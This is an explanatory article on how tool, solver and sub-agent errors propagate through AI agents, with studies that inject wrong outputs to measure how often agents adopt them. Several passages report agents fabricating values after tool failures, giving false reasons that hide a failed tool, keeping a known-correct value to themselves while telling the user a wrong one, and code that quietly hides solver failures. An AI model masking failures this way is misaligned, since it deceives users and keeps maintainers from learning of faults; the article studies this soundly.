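# How errors spread when AI agents rely on fallible tools and solvers

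## What happens when an agent hands part of a task to a tool?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in steps, calling external systems, known as tools, and reading what they return. A tool can be a calculator, a code runner, a search engine, a company database or a second language model. It can also be a solver, a program that takes a formally stated problem, such as a delivery schedule or a set of logical constraints, and returns a solution. Tools make up for what a model lacks. Its training data ends at some date and doesn't include the private records of the bank or airline that deploys it, and it makes mistakes in long calculations. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, note that a tool is the only way to get live readings and private records.

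Tools also go wrong. They can return outdated prices or time out, and a second language model used as a tool makes its own mistakes. Most earlier work on tool use treated choosing the right tool as the main difficulty. *Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) studied what happens when the tool itself errs, and found that models given a deliberately broken calculator tended to copy its results.

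### One delegation, step by step

Suppose a traveller asks an agent whether €850 will cover a €220 flight and five nights in Lisbon in June. The agent has no hotel prices, so it needs to search for them and then calculate the total.

The agent first has to decide whether to delegate. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) says an agent that could pass work to other agents can do the task alone, use a sub-agent whose abilities it knows fully, use another agent that has earned its trust, or try a new one. The choice is simpler with ordinary tools, and the model usually makes it from a short description of each tool's purpose and inputs.

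OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, describes what happens next. The application sends the model a request and a list of tools. The model replies with a tool call, here a search for Lisbon hotel prices in June. The application runs the search and sends the output back to the model, which then either answers the traveller or makes another call. The model only writes the call and later reads the output, which is text in whatever format the developer chooses. According to the guide, "The model will interpret that string as needed."

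The return is the text that the tool sends back to the agent. If it reads "€110 per night", the agent can't tell from the text whether the price is from this June or from three years ago, unless the tool supplies a date. Developers can require a return to have a certain form, and software can check that the price is a number, but €110 and €140 would both pass that check, whichever is correct.

Sun and colleagues give each part of this exchange a symbol:

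| Symbol | Meaning | In the Lisbon example |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ | the task | does the trip fit €850? |
| $i$ | the tool input | the search query |
| $c$ | the context, meaning everything else the agent has to go on | the dates, the flight price, the tool's description, earlier error messages |
| $t_\theta$ | the tool | the search engine |
| $o$ | the return | €110 per night |
| $\hat{y}$ | the final answer | "yes, €770 in total" |

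The small $\theta$ stands for the parameters of a tool that has learned from data, such as an image recogniser, and is therefore never perfect. An asterisk marks the ideal version of a quantity. If hotels actually cost €140 a night, then $o^*$ is €140, the trip costs €920, and the right answer is no.

### Where a wrong return comes from

A tool's result can be wrong because of the input, the context or the tool itself. The agent may have left the month out of its query, so the search engine found a winter price. Sun and colleagues observe that a malformed input usually triggers an error message, as when a model writes "15 x 58" for a calculator that expects an asterisk. There is no error message when the input is well formed but its content is wrong.

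It is harder to blame anyone for missing context. If the traveller is bringing a partner but never mentioned it, €110 is the correct price for a room that doesn't suit them. Sun and colleagues give the example of a household robot that cannot detect what is in a closed cupboard until it opens the door.

And the tool can fail even when the query and the context are both perfect, because the search engine's index is old or its ranking is poor. (Each kind of tool has its own ways of failing.)

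Sun and colleagues put the three conditions into one line:

$$d(i,i^*)<\epsilon_i \;\wedge\; d(c,c^*)<\epsilon_c \;\wedge\; d(t_\theta,t_{\theta^*})<\epsilon_t \;\Rightarrow\; d(o,o^*)<\epsilon$$

Here $d$ measures how far a quantity is from its ideal version, and each $\epsilon$ is a tolerance. If the input, context and tool are all close enough to ideal, the return is too. Sun and colleagues also write that a good return requires all three. The formula omits this converse and is safer without it, because two errors can cancel and still produce a good return.

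The agent sees the same "€110" whether its query was bad or the tool's index is outdated. A better query fixes the first problem, but an outdated index would still return an outdated price, so the agent would need a different tool.

Not every wrong return needs a remedy. Sun and colleagues count a deviation as critical only when it lowers the quality of the final answer:

$$d(o,o^*)>\epsilon \;\Rightarrow\; s(\hat{y}\mid o)<s(\hat{y}\mid o^*)$$

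where $s$ is the score on the task. Their illustration is a robot whose object detector labels a tomato as an apple. That is fatal if the job involves the tomato, while a mistake about the bread on the same counter would matter much less.

The Lisbon budget leaves €630 for the hotel, or €126 a night. If the tool returns €130 instead of the true rate of €140, the error is harmless because the answer is still no. A return of €110 would change the answer to yes. The tolerance is about €14, but only because the traveller asked a yes-or-no question. If the traveller had asked what the hotel would cost, an error of €1 a night would change the total by €5. A return of €170 is off by €30 and still gives the right verdict, so a plain distance in euros is the wrong choice of $d$ for this task. An agent in the middle of a task cannot compute any of this because it does not have $o^*$. The threshold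 is mainly useful to people who grade agents, because it keeps them from counting harmless errors as failures.

### Signalled and silent failures

A tool failure is signalled when it is reported explicitly, for example by an error code or a timeout. A silent failure, such as an outdated price, looks like a normal result but is wrong, stale, incomplete or unusable.

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, deliberately caused both kinds. A timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter each gave the agent an error message. In the quiet condition, the call succeeded and returned data of the right type and shape, but the content was wrong. For instance, a list was missing an item, or a number was off by 20 to 60 percent. The €110 price, which was 21 percent too low, falls within that range.

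In the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to external systems, a tool's result can include an error flag named "isError" (*Tools*, 2026). If an agent asks for a flight on a past date, the tool can set the flag to true and add a message that the date must be in the future. The agent can then correct the date and try again.

An error message helps only if it reaches the model. *Input validation errors as tool execution errors*, a proposal that changed the Model Context Protocol standard, describes how Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, would send a date in 2024 and then repeat the failing call three times. The surrounding application had not passed the error message on to the model, so the model could not learn from it. Under the current standard, applications should pass such input errors on to the model.

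A missing error flag is also weaker evidence than it looks. In their 2004 taxonomy of system failures, Avižienis et al., in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, point out that signals come from checking mechanisms, which can themselves fail, either by raising a false alarm or by missing a real fault. "No error" means that no check fired. (Readers of that older literature should beware of the vocabulary. There a "silent failure" is a system that delivers no output at all, and the outdated hotel price would be an "unsignaled" failure.)

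Some silent failures are harder to detect than others. Sethi and colleagues built six types in which the tool reports the status "ok" but returns nothing usable: the value is garbled, blacked out, expired, cut off, or absent in one of two ways. A careful reader could spot most of these, since "#Zx!!" is plainly not a price. Sethi and colleagues judge a return by whether it holds valid data for the question, so even a true return can fail. "Query executed, no rows returned" may accurately report the result of a hotel database search, but it doesn't give the price of a room. An agent that reads it as zero will tell the traveller that the whole trip costs €220. The hardest failure to detect is a plausible number with no visible defect. For this case, Sun and colleagues see only indirect clues: a second tool that disagrees, or the same tool giving different results on repeated tries.

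### Inherited, amplified, masked

In the simplest case, the agent passes on a wrong return in its working text unchanged, writing that hotels cost €110 a night. Later tools offer little protection. The calculator correctly multiplies 110 by five, but it doesn't check whether 110 is the right price. Avižienis et al. describe the general pattern, in which one component's failure reaches the next component as an external fault.

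*PlanBench-XL* (2026), a test of long tasks across large collections of tools, found agents doing this. They reused the plausible wrong value in 42.2 percent of cases after a silent failure, but never passed the error message into a later call after an explicit one. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave six models 54 tasks that, like the Lisbon budget, require the agent to retrieve a fact and then calculate with it. Accuracy was above 98 percent when the tool results were correct and between about 20 and 26 percent when both results were wrong.

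An error is amplified when later steps make it larger or more consequential. Multiplying by five nights turns a €30 error into a €150 one. As a share of the total, the error shrinks from 21 to 16 percent because the flight price is correct. But its consequence grows, because the slightly low price changes the answer from "no" to "yes". If the agent can also make bookings, it may pay for a room that the traveller cannot afford or cancel.

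Masking hides the error from the user. If the search times out and the agent gives €110 from memory as though it had looked the price up, that is fabrication, because the agent states as fact a value that no tool output supports. Sethi and colleagues describe a subtler version, in which a bank's tool returns a garbled balance and the agent replies that it is not able to access account balances. The reply contains no false number, but the stated reason is false, and the customer never learns that the tool failed.

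An agent can even mask an error by fixing it. If it notices that €110 is out of date, finds €140 on another site and doesn't report the error, the traveller gets the right answer. But whoever maintains the search tool won't learn of the problem, and the next agent may not notice the outdated price. Engineers have long known this trade-off from "fault masking", an accepted technique in which spare components routinely compensate for faulty ones. Avižienis et al. warn that it can conceal the gradual loss of those spares, so practical systems usually pair it with error detection.

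An agent can both adopt a tool's error and hide it from the user. Yang and colleagues found cases where agents questioned a tool's result in their reasoning traces (the working notes a model writes before it answers) and even mentioned the correct value, but then gave the user the wrong one without a warning.

### When is it a mistake to accept a return?

The terms for relying too much or too little on a tool come from research on human operators. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) used "misuse" for overreliance on automation. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) pairs it with "disuse", the rejection of automation that would have helped. It cites the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew failed to step in when the navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. It also cites paper mills where operators rejected automatic controllers. An agent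 over-relies on a tool when it accepts a result even though the evidence available to it favours doubt. It under-relies when it rejects or ignores a result that it had good reason to accept.

Both definitions depend on the evidence available at the time, but many studies of people who take advice from AI have used a simpler test, which is whether people accept the advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that this test measures luck. If a person is right 60 percent of the time and an adviser is right 99.999 percent of the time, the person should follow the adviser when unsure, even on the rare occasion when the adviser is wrong. The paper proposes grading the person's strategy instead, by whether they followed whichever party they could expect to do better.

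Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define the reliance level $\gamma$ as the probability that a decision-maker follows advice when it differs from their own answer. They compare this with $\gamma^r$, the reliance level of an ideally rational decision-maker with the same information. A decision-maker over-relies if their level is above $\gamma^r$ and under-relies if it is below.

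An agent that accepts the right number of tool answers can still make avoidable errors by accepting the wrong ones. Suppose an agent and a tool disagree in 100 cases. The tool is right in 80, the agent is right in the other 20, and the evidence is good enough to tell which is which. A rational agent accepts the tool's answer in those 80 cases and gets all 100 right. An agent that accepts 80 of the tool's answers at random has the same reliance level but gets about 68 right, fewer than the 80 it would get by accepting all of them. Guo and colleagues call this second kind of loss "discrimination loss", and telling the agent to trust its tools less would not fix it.

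Their framework assumes that the decision-maker starts with its own answer. The agent has none for the Lisbon hotel, which is why it searched. Avižienis et al. define trust as accepted dependence and add that the acceptance may be unwilling, since there may be no alternative. If the search engine is usually right and €110 is an ordinary price for a hotel room, accepting that price is the best policy available to the agent, even when the price turns out to be wrong.

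This makes experiments harder to grade. Yang and colleagues warn that how often agents adopt wrong tool results does not by itself establish overreliance, since tools exist to supply what the model lacks. They also count how often a wrong result displaces an answer the model gets right without the tool in at least two of three attempts. That is better evidence of overreliance, but it is still not conclusive in every case, because a model that is right two times in three may have good reason to defer to a tool that is right nineteen times in twenty.

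The verdict changes when the tool's output gives reason for doubt. The agent should search again if the price comes back as €11 a night, or if a second site lists a different price, such as €140. If the calculator returns 5,500 for five times 110, the agent can redo the multiplication itself. When it can't check anything, it can still tell the traveller where the price came from and how old it is, and the traveller can call the hotel.

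## How do calculators, code runners, solvers and search tools go wrong?

A working calculator rarely gets a multiplication wrong, unlike the one Sun and colleagues broke on purpose. Deterministic tools always return the same output for the same input, and Sun and colleagues attribute most errors with these tools to the inputs they receive.

### Calculators and code runners

Even a calculator that works as designed can return a number the user would reject. Most software stores decimals in a fixed number of binary digits, so it has to round. In Python's floating-point arithmetic, 10¹⁶ + 1 − 10¹⁶ gives 0, because the format has too few digits to store 10¹⁶ + 1 exactly.

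Overflow happens when a whole number is too large for its storage. A 32-bit integer can't exceed 2,147,483,647. In NumPy, a widely used numerical library for Python, multiplying 70,000 by 70,000 in arrays of such integers gives 605,032,704 instead of 4,900,000,000, with no warning. An angle can also be in the wrong units. The sine of 30 degrees is 0.5, but the sine functions in most programming languages take radians, so entering 30 returns −0.99.

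A code runner executes whatever program it receives, including a wrong one. *Formalize, Don't Optimize* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested programs that three language models (GPT-5.3-Codex, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2) wrote for 100 combinatorial problems, such as scheduling bus drivers. The researchers ran the programs on 4,577 instances and checked every solution. When the models wrote their own search algorithms in plain Python, between 14 and 39 percent of the returned solutions were wrong, depending on the model. Some broke a rule of the problem. Others met every rule but weren't the best solution, which the task asked for.

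Adding a request for an efficient program to the prompt raised the share of wrong solutions from DeepSeek-V3.2, the weakest model, from 39 to 48 percent. In some programs, a model had replaced an exhaustive search with a local approximation.

In a separate part of the experiment, the models had to call a solver from their Python code. They tended to wrap the call in an error handler that passed hard cases to a search loop they had written themselves, and Wang and colleagues had to forbid this. Such a handler can hide a failure that the solver reported, because the program returns a solution whether or not the solver succeeded.

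### Search and data services

A search can go wrong in other ways besides an outdated index. *Beyond Function Calling* (Tian, Shi and colleagues, 2026) sorts tool faults by where they arise. A tool's documentation may be out of date because a field has been renamed or a number's unit has changed. In the Lisbon example, the agent might read a price for the whole stay as a price per night.

The software between the agent and the tool can also drop, shorten or replace part of a request. For example, if the agent asks for a hotel price in June and an adapter discards the date, the search engine returns tonight's price. Rereading the query would not reveal the problem, because the query was correct. Other faults include timeouts, sources that contradict each other, and incomplete results, such as a list cut off after the tenth hotel that can look the same as a complete list of ten.

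Tian and colleagues injected these faults into 1,106 test tasks. The mix of faults in their test therefore doesn't show how often each one occurs in live services. (A sub-agent, which is another AI agent called as a tool, can fail in any of these ways, since it usually depends on tools of its own.)

### The right answer to the wrong problem

Users usually describe their problems in ordinary language, so the agent has to translate them for the solver. If the agent mistranslates a problem, the solver gives a correct answer to a problem the user doesn't have.

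Suppose a workshop makes two products. A batch of the first earns €300 and a batch of the second earns €200, so $x$ and $y$ batches earn $3x+2y$ in hundreds of euros. The machines can handle four batches in total, the material sets a second limit, and customers will buy at most three batches of the first product:

$$\max\; 3x+2y \quad\text{subject to}\quad x+y\le 4,\quad x+3y\le 6,\quad x\le 3,\quad x,y\ge 0$$

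This is a linear programme, so its best value, if it has one, occurs at a corner of the region the limits allow. The corners are (0,0), (3,0), (3,1) and (0,2), with values of 0, 9, 11 and 4. The best plan is (3,1), which earns 11.

Suppose the agent overlooks the sentence about customers and omits $x\le 3$. The corner (3,0) moves to (4,0), where the profit is 12. The solver returns 12 with the status "optimal" and no error. The status is accurate because no plan earns more under the limits the solver received. A certificate, which is extra output for checking a solution without solving the problem again, would also confirm the 12. But the workshop can sell only three of the four batches, so it earns 9 instead of the 11 it could have earned.

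Some omissions don't even change the answer. If the agent leaves out the material limit, $x+3y\le 6$, the solver still returns 11 at (3,1), because the other two limits are enough to cap the profit:

$$3x+2y = 2(x+y)+x \le 8+3 = 11$$

Anyone who compared this result with the right answer would accept the program as correct. Now suppose the two profits swap, so the workshop wants to maximise $2x+3y$. The best plan is still (3,1), now worth 9. The faulty program returns 12 at (0,4), a plan that needs twice the material the workshop has.

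Missing limits are only one kind of mistranslation. *OptiMind* (2025) found that a model's errors recurred across related problems, including omitted capacity limits, swapped signs for goods flowing in and out, and whole-number restrictions that the text gave no reason for. *OptArgus* (2026) lists dozens of types, including a reversed objective. If the agent minimises the workshop's profit by mistake, the solver returns a plan to make nothing and labels that plan optimal too.

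### How often do models misstate optimisation problems?

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answers, Costly Models*, gave 11 language models the same 561 optimisation tasks and compared the results with verified reference values. The models got 69 percent of the 6,171 attempts right. In 4,602 attempts the solver reported "optimal", but 338 of those results, or 7.3 percent, had the wrong value. This error rate was 1.9 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 15 percent for Qwen 3 32B. Claude Opus 4.6 had more "optimal" results than GPT-5.5 but fewer correct answers, so ranking models by their number of "optimal" results could put them in the wrong order.

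Two groups of tasks, one of which involved products of variables, made up 9 percent of the benchmark but produced 32 percent of the wrong "optimal" results. The overall figure of 7.3 percent probably understates mistranslation, because Li and colleagues compared only the values and would count a program like the one without the material limit as correct.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ORSMT*, compared the mathematical formulations that models wrote with the models' solver code. Six sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open models from 2024, wrote both for each of 3,034 problems. An exact check could compare the two in 9,772 cases, and in about a fifth of them the code described a different problem from the mathematics. Of the 7,867 matching pairs, 42 percent still failed to give the right answer, which suggests that these models often misread the problem before they wrote any code.

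Wang and colleagues found that handing the search to a solver helped but did not eliminate errors. When the AI models used OR-Tools, an optimisation package with a Python interface, to state the problem, 11 to 16 percent of the returned solutions were wrong. With MiniZinc, a specialised modelling language that rejects many ill-formed models before solving starts, about 8 to 11 percent were wrong. However, the MiniZinc programs returned a solution less often and solved fewer instances overall.

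The researchers then examined 750 of the wrong OR-Tools solutions by hand and traced every one to a mistranslation:

- In 38 percent, the model had dropped one or two constraints from a long description, as in the workshop example.
- In 36 percent, the model and the checker had interpreted the required output format differently. The benchmark's wording may deserve some of the blame for these.
- In 16 percent, the model had recognised a famous problem and written that one down instead of the one described.
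- In 10 percent, it had misread a zero or negative number that had a special meaning in the data.

These shares are rough because the 750 solutions came from only 12 problems and three models, and so from a few dozen programs at most.

### Logic and theorem proving

A single wrong symbol can change the meaning of a translation into logic. "Every student passed" should become $\forall x\,(\text{Student}(x)\rightarrow\text{Passed}(x))$, meaning that anything that is a student passed. If the agent writes $\wedge$ ("and") instead of the arrow, the formula means that everything is a student who passed. From that formula, a logic solver will correctly deduce that the college's caretaker is a student. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) lists this error along with lost negations, reversed implications and confusion between "all" and "some". According to *Improving Symbolic Translation of Language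 Models for Logical Reasoning* (2026), standard parsers and provers catch ungrammatical formulas, but not grammatical ones with the wrong meaning.

In *FOL-Proof*, Clark and Katz (2026) had three small models translate the premises and questions of three reasoning benchmarks into formulas for a deterministic reasoner. Translations from the best model on each benchmark led the reasoner to a wrong answer on 13, 11 and 1 percent of the questions it answered. Longer sentences were much harder to translate. On a benchmark whose sentences each combined seven to ten predicates, 43 percent of the translations were malformed, and 60 percent of the rest didn't match the reference. Clark and Katz chose models that are cheap to run, so the figures are weak evidence about stronger ones.

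Some sentences have no single correct translation into formal logic. "Every student read a book" could mean that all the students read the same book, or that each read a book, not necessarily the same one. A solver can work with either reading, so the agent may have to ask the user which one is right.

In theorem proving, the usual tool is a proof assistant such as Lean, which checks every step of a formal proof. If the agent writes both the theorem and the proof, Lean can't check whether the theorem is the one the user wanted. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum". A version that doesn't require the set to be non-empty is false, while another plausible-looking version is trivially true. In a pilot study with graduate-level analysis, 19 percent of the formal statements did not keep the original meaning. *Beyond Correctness*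 (2026) describes cruder failures, in which Lean accepted an empty file, a definition that reduced a mathematical concept to the word "True", and a file that contained only half of the theorem.

In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) asked an agent built on GPT-5.2 to translate 227 university-level mathematical statements into Lean. Lean accepted 198 of the translations as well formed. Two language models then judged whether each accepted translation kept the original meaning, and three human reviewers examined the 67 that the models rejected. A majority of the reviewers confirmed errors in 54 of them, or 27 percent of the translations Lean had accepted.

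One of these formal statements was false, though nothing in it looked like a mistake. It was about a set of matrices that is closed under products and inverses. In the textbook theorem, such a set contains the identity matrix. But Lean's mathematical library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero, so a set with only the zero matrix in it meets every condition and doesn't contain the identity.

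Newer models do much better on this test. Lean accepted 94 percent of GPT-6 Astra's statements and 96 percent of Claude Opus 5.5's, with neither model using tools. An automated judge rejected 54 statements, and a review of these found only four translation errors. The true number may be higher, since nobody reviewed the statements that the judge accepted. Both models may also have seen the textbooks in training, and Claude Opus 5.5 helped review its own work. Even so, the drop in errors is large enough that error rates from older models are a poor guide to current ones.

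### Defects in the solvers themselves

Like other programs, solvers have bugs, and those in SMT solvers are the best studied. An SMT solver decides whether any values satisfy a logical formula that can include arithmetic. If the agent uses one to check whether some plan for the workshop earns at least 11, the correct result is "sat", for satisfiable, with (3,1) as an example. If no such plan existed, the correct result would be "unsat".

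In *Once4All*, Sun, Yang and Zhou (2025) generated about ten million formulas and ran them on Z3 and cvc5, two leading SMT solvers. They looked for formulas that crashed a solver or on which the two solvers disagreed. They found 727, which they reduced to 45 bug reports. The developers confirmed 43 of the bugs and had fixed 40 by publication.

Of the 45 bugs, 35 were crashes, which an agent would notice. In six, the solver correctly returned "sat" but gave an example that broke the formula, as (4,0) would in the workshop problem. The other four produced the wrong verdict. An agent can catch a bad example by substituting its numbers into the formula, but it can't check a false "unsat" this way because that verdict comes with no example.

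These counts don't give a failure rate for ordinary use. Sun, Yang and Zhou started from formulas that had exposed bugs before, which makes failures more likely than in normal work. On the other hand, comparing two solvers can't reveal an error they share. Most of the bugs affected only development versions, so an agent using an official release would avoid them, but three had been in Z3 for more than six years.

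Still, ten million formulas designed to trigger bugs exposed only ten silent ones. In the studies above, misstated problems caused wrong answers far more often, though those studies tested different solvers. An agent with a suspicious result should therefore check its own formulation first.

### Which failures announce themselves?

| Tool | Usually signalled | Usually silent |
|---|---|---|
| Calculator or numerical library | malformed expression, division by zero | rounding, integer overflow, wrong unit |
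| Code runner | crash, timeout | a program that computes the wrong thing |
| Search or data service | timeout, rejected request | stale or missing content, a dropped search term |
| Optimiser | no feasible plan, no upper limit on profit | missing limit, reversed objective |
| Logic solver or proof assistant | syntax error, crash | wrong connective, missing condition, wrong verdict |

The same kind of mistake can cause an error that the solver reports or one that it doesn't. *SemOPT* (2026) groups infeasible problems with crashes because the solver reports both, but mistranslation can also make a problem infeasible. If the agent writes that the workshop must make at least five batches of the first product, no plan fits within the limit of four, and the solver reports that the problem is infeasible. When a mistranslation removed a limit, the solver reported no error.

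Li and colleagues found that 82 percent of unsuccessful attempts ended without an "optimal" status, so most failures were visible. The survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026) attributes only 21 to 31 percent of failures to pure coding errors and much of the rest to faulty formulations. Both findings can hold because Li and colleagues counted what the solver reported, while the survey counted causes, and some faulty formulations cause the solver to report a problem. The mix of visible and hidden failures depends heavily on the task. The survey cites a test on problems with several interacting parts in which 91.1 percent of DeepSeek-V3.2's programs produced a feasible solution, but only 0.5 percent had the correct formulation.

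Giving a model Lean's error messages can also raise the share of accepted statements that fail the check for meaning. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues compared GPT-5.2 with and without access to these messages. When the model couldn't see them, Lean accepted 54 of the 227 statements, of which 45 passed the check and nine failed. When the model could see them and revise its work, Lean accepted 203, of which 127 passed and 76 failed.

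## How often do agents adopt wrong outputs?

In 2024, Sun and colleagues gave five language models arithmetic problems along with the output of a calculator that was always wrong. They generated 300 equations, such as 9 × (20 + 7), each with three whole numbers and two operations. They corrupted each correct answer by changing a digit (25 to 21), changing the number of digits (25 to 205) or reversing the sign (25 to −25).

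| Accuracy (%) | Best score without a tool | Correct calculator | Broken calculator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 85.3 | 98.7 | 22.7 |
| GPT-4 | 89.7 | 97.7 | 76.0 |
| Command-R | 63.3 | 86.3 | 16.0 |
| Command-R+ | 77.3 | 93.7 | 56.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 90.3 | 98.3 | 83.7 |

The paper's main text gives 47 percent as the largest drop below the best score without a tool. That figure fits the result for Command-R, but the appendix shows a drop of 63 points for GPT-3.5.

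Some of these losses come from differences between the prompts. The first column shows each model's score with the best of three prompts. For four of the models, that prompt included worked examples, while the prompt with the broken calculator had none. When GPT-4 answered directly, with no tool or examples, it scored 64.0 percent, which was lower than its score with the broken calculator. GPT-3.5 scored 61.0 percent in the same condition, so the broken calculator still lowered its score by about 38 points.

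The models tended to justify the wrong numbers they copied from the calculator with made-up reasoning. Accuracy doesn't measure how often they copied one, because a model can also ignore the calculator and make its own mistake. The adoption rate is a more direct measure of how often an agent carries the injected wrong value into its final answer.

### Wrong returns from three tools

Yang and colleagues measured adoption rates for 14 models, most of them small or inexpensive, such as GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Unlike the models in the calculator test, these made real tool calls. The researchers intercepted each tool result and changed only the part relevant to the answer.

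The web search experiment used 418 factual questions. The agent chose its own queries and could search as often as it liked. A separate language model rewrote the search results to support one of three kinds of wrong answer. If the question was who the German chancellor is, the results might give Olaf Scholz, who is a former chancellor, the answer to an unrelated question, such as "11", or an invented name, such as "Teslan Fengrave". The model also removed the right answer from the results, so further searches could only confirm the wrong one.

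The second tool was a sub-agent that summarised documents. The agent had to deliver summaries of three papers or novels, and the sub-agent returned five sentences on each without the original text. In one version, the researchers replaced a main claim with a false one. For example, the summary of the paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind most language models, described it as using convolution instead of attention. In another version, they kept the true claims and added a false one.

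The third tool was a code runner, which the agents used for 300 one-step calculations. After each successful run, the researchers changed every number $o$ in the output to

$$o' = s\cdot o\cdot r^{d}, \qquad r = 1+\frac{p}{100}$$

The parameter $p$ sets the size of the error, from 1 to 100 for a plausible error and from 101 to 10,000 for a large one. The direction $d$ makes the number larger (+1) or smaller (−1), and $s$ keeps its sign (+1) or reverses it (−1). With $p=20$, a correct result of 200 becomes 240, 166.67, −240 or −166.67. The factor stayed the same throughout each problem, so running the program again gave the same wrong number.

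The researchers counted adoption only in search runs where the wrong value reached the agent. The override rate is the adoption rate on items the model got right without a tool in at least two of three attempts.

| Mean over 14 models (%) | Web search | Sub-agent | Code runner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the tool | 54.7 | 28.8 | 85.3 |
| Adoption rate, plausible errors | 68.0 | 40.1 | 35.5 |
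| Override rate, plausible errors | 56.4 | 26.8 | 33.5 |

An answer that names a former chancellor, a false claim about a paper and a number that is 20 percent too high are different kinds of error with no common scale, so these figures can't be used to rank the tools by how much agents trust them.

### Why override is stronger evidence

The 68 percent for search includes many questions that the models couldn't have answered alone, like the one about hotel prices in Lisbon. The override rate leaves out most of these cases. On another question, all 14 models knew without a tool that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth. After reading corrupted search results, several answered Albert II, a monkey that reached space but never orbit.

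The four GPT models in the test solved 85 to 94 percent of the calculations on their own. With the corrupted code runner, they gave the wrong result on 49 to 60 percent of the problems they had solved without it. The sub-agent figure is much less certain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 15 to 41 percent, because the models could rarely summarise the documents correctly from memory.

Even a high override rate can be partly reasonable, because a model with no other evidence should accept a more reliable tool's answer, although it will lose some right answers by doing so. The code runner's instructions also encouraged the agents to rely on it, as they included the sentence "Use the tool to solve the problem."

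That defence weakens when the return itself looks odd, so the implausible errors make a better test of overreliance than the plausible ones.

### Which errors get through?

In web search, the agents adopted the answer to an unrelated question, such as "11" when asked to name a chancellor, in 12.6 percent of cases. They adopted invented names and absurd numbers in 36.9 percent, perhaps because an invented name is the right kind of answer to a question about a person. On questions the models could answer without a tool, the rates were 6.6 percent for unrelated answers and 26.8 percent for invented names and absurd numbers. The 6.6 percent is small but hard to explain, because the models could have answered those questions correctly themselves.

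For calculations, the sign of the wrong answer mattered most. The agents adopted 56.3 percent of plausible errors that kept the correct sign and 14.7 percent of those that reversed it. The average of 35.5 percent depends on the researchers' choice to reverse the sign in half of the problems. A faulty program that never changed a sign would probably have misled these agents more often than that average.

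Some reversed signs were also easier to spot than others. The problems with powers used only positive numbers, so a negative result was impossible. Nine of the 14 models adopted between 45 and 55 percent of the wrong results on these problems, about the same share as an agent that accepted every positive number and rejected every negative one. Logarithms can be negative, and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, adopted every wrong result on the logarithm problems. Across all models, the adoption rate was 13 percent for addition and 57 percent for logarithms, which are much harder to estimate without a tool.

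Even when the code runner's result was off by a factor of between 2 and 101, mean adoption was 24.5 percent. GPT-5.4-nano adopted these large errors almost as often as plausible ones, at 54.7 percent compared with 60.4 percent.

Agents adopted the sub-agent's added claims 27.3 percent of the time and its replaced claims 40.1 percent of the time. The difference doesn't show that agents were more suspicious of additions, because an agent writing a summary has to leave things out and may drop a false claim simply because it seems minor.

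Models adopted wrong answers more often for facts that change quickly. The adoption rate was 59.7 percent for facts that never change, 66.1 percent for those that change slowly and 76.6 percent for those that change fast, but the override rate was similar across the three groups, at 53.9, 53.6 and 56.1 percent. Adoption probably rose because models know fewer of the fast-changing facts, not because they defer more on the ones they know. Some of the plausible wrong answers had also once been correct, so a model with old training data might have given them without using the search engine.

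### Do larger models resist better?

Larger models usually adopted fewer errors than smaller ones from the same family, but the advantage varied by tool. Google's 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model adopted 22.5 percent of the sub-agent's plausible errors, while the 12-billion-parameter version adopted 61.4 percent. With the code runner, their rates were almost equal, at 20.4 and 21.0 percent. GPT-OSS-120B did slightly worse with the code runner than the smaller GPT-OSS model.

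Reasoning before answering helped more consistently. Yang and colleagues compared two sizes of Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba, with and without reasoning. In the larger model, reasoning cut adoption of plausible errors from 75.7 to 57.7 percent for search and from 37.9 to 19.2 percent for code. For the sub-agent, adoption fell only from 38.6 to 35.5 percent, and the override rate didn't fall.

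Resistance to one tool's errors also did not carry over to another's. Muse Glimmer adopted 4.9 percent of the plausible code errors but 67.7 percent of the plausible errors in search results. Developers therefore learn little about how an agent will handle a bad web page by testing it with a broken calculator.

Most of the 14 models were small, so Yang and colleagues also tested four stronger ones: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. This test covered only plausible search errors, with 90 questions and one run per question. The four models adopted 49 to 59 percent of the wrong answers that reached them, and their override rates were 33 to 40 percent.

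These override rates are below the average of 56.4 percent in the main test, which suggests that more capable models do somewhat better. The comparison is rough, though, because a question counted here if the model answered it correctly even once without the tool. The sample is also too small to rank the four models. The confidence interval for Claude Sonnet 5's override rate, for example, runs from 14 to 55 percent.

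### Harder tasks with a single tool

One-step sums and trivia questions are unlike most work people give agents. Yang and colleagues therefore repeated the test on three harder sets of tasks, using plausible errors.

| Task | Tool | Models | Adoption (%) | Override (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need two to four linked facts | Web search | 3 | 58.9 | 47.3 |
| Questions about a long document | Sub-agent | 7 | 94.7 | 91.9 |
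| Word problems with large numbers | Code runner | 7 | 21.5 | 21.4 |

The long-document result is the weakest evidence of overreliance in the table, even though it looks alarming. The agent saw a question with four possible answers and a report of eight to ten sentences, but never the document itself. The researchers had changed the sentence in the report that decided the answer. Without the report, the models answered correctly 40 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for random guessing, so some of the correct answers that the report displaced must have been lucky guesses. When the report was correct, the models scored 99 percent, so following it was clearly their best policy. The experiment does show how completely an agent depends on a sub-agent that reads for it.

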